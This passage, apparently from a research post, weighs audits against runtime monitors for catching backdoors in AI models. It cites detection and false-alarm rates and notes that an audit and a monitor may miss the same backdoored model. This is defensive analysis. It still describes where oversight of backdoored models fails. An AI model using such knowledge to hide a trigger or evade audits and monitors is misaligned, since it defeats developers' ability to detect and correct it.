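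Passing an audit is only limited evidence that a model has no backdoor. In Microsoft's test, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly cleared 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that a developer who detects misalignment may have no good response, because existing methods might not fix it even with great effort, and it would be hard to delay development for long. This could be true whether an audit or a monitor detected the problem.

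### Combining the two

The theorems give developers a reason to use the input when they have it, but not to delay auditing. Outside ARC, *ServeGuard* (2026) draws a similar lesson from undetectable backdoors. It defends against them relative to a monitor that everyone knows about in advance, rather than trying to detect them in a model's weights. This still involves checking the model, but for a narrower property than having no backdoor.

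An audit can make monitoring more practical. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If a company monitored all its models at the false-alarm rate above, it could get ten million false alarms for each natural trigger. Microsoft's automatic scan flagged about 91% of edited checkpoints and 10% of clean ones. If the company used its strictest monitor only on models flagged by such a scan, it would avoid about 90% of the false alarms and still cover about 91% of the models with backdoors. The company would still want some monitoring on the other models, because other kinds of backdoor might be harder to find.

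Monitoring can help auditors, because a confirmed alarm gives them a trigger to study. If they collect enough triggers, they may be able to learn the rule behind them, as Kaneko's defenders did.

An audit and a monitor may fail on the same model, because a network too obscure for an auditor to understand may also defeat a detector that relies on reading the network's mechanism. The share of triggers that get past both could therefore be higher than the product of the two miss rates. If an audit missed 27% of backdoored models and a monitor missed 2% of triggers, for example, that product would be about 0.5%.

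Mechanistic monitoring and full auditing both depend on understanding how a network computes its answers, so research on explaining those computations would help with either. Until such explanations exist, the choice depends largely on what the model can do. A bank that can reverse its model's bad decisions can start with a monitor and investigate the model if an alarm turns out to be real. A developer whose agent could do irreversible harm has to audit it before letting it act.
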